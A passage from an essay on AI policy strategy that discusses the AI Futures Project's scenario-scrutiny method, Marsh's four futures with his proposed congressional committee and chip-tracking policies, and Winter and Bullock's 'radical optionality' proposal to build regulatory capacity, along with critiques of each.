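The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes a test for individual policies. A policy's advocate writes a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each person, company and government is acting in its own interests. If the advocate cannot write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

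For instance, many people want the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence. To write a scenario, they would have to explain what the government would do with a one-year lead. The group also applied the method to its own plan. In an early draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. The writers realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This changed what they thought governments should do now.

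The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenario writers can become attached to one future, and that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. It therefore recommends writing many scenarios and choosing policies that work in most of them. One reader objected that leaders often act on ego or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be misleading.

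Marsh used this kind of scrutiny to choose early priorities for the US government. He compared four futures. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research. In Plan C, a fairly careful company leads a race with little government involvement. In Plan D, the leading company does not care about safety. Marsh considers Plan A the best and the least likely.

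Marsh is confident in only two policies. One is a joint select committee of Congress on artificial general intelligence, which could sit for two years, hold hearings and compel company leaders to testify. The other is a package of chip policies. The government would keep a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them, and develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. If the United States and China reached a deal, this equipment would let companies keep selling AI services instead of unplugging their chips. He expects installing and checking the equipment would take a few thousand trained people.

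The committee could appeal to people of most worldviews, since it would gather information and not regulate anything. The chip package is less widely acceptable. Marsh tested it against four futures in which AI soon becomes extremely powerful, so the test shows at most that the package is robust within the superintelligence view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and oppose building systems for nonproliferation, and Nvidia objects to remote control of its chips. Someone with the normal-technology view would want to add a fifth future, in which AI develops gradually and officials find other uses for a switch that stops companies from training models.

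### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on their ability to regulate well later. They want disclosure and reporting rules, independent audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for weights, and many more technical experts in public service. They also favour definitions that an agency can update. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, for example, would have been out of date within months of the bill's passage. By then DeepSeek had a leading model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million.

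In the invented example's terms, Winter and Bullock want to raise w and keep both open release and licensing available. For the same reason, they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Congress passes so few laws that it would probably neither repeal the ban nor fill the gap.

Winter and Bullock use expected value to justify the spending, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would repay the cost many times over. But they oppose restrictions because of uncertainty, since governments have a poor record of predicting technology. A critic could ask why the same enormous stakes don't also justify an expensive restriction that has a 5% chance of preventing disaster. Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions can make things worse, for example by moving research to authoritarian countries, while wasted public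 money does comparatively little harm. That is plausible for hiring experts, but it is a judgement about effects and likelihoods, so the strategy still depends on forecasts.

Better-equipped regulators may also find more reasons to intervene. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to supervise these regulators, and they leave out wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them. Two months after they published the essay, the Commerce Department used existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The episode gives some support to their warning that an unprepared government will still act, and may act clumsily. It also shows why their critics worry about any government that can act quickly.

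Winter and Bullock tell readers who want stricter rules to support the programme anyway, since it can pass now and does not prevent anyone from campaigning for more. Whether that is good advice depends on how much political attention the programme uses up and how much time is left. By their own account, governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. Someone who expects decades of gradual change would lose little except public money by supporting the programme. But anyone who shares the much shorter timelines that the AI Futures Project published in November 2026 would expect the new institutions to arrive too late, and would have much more reason to press for a pause at once.
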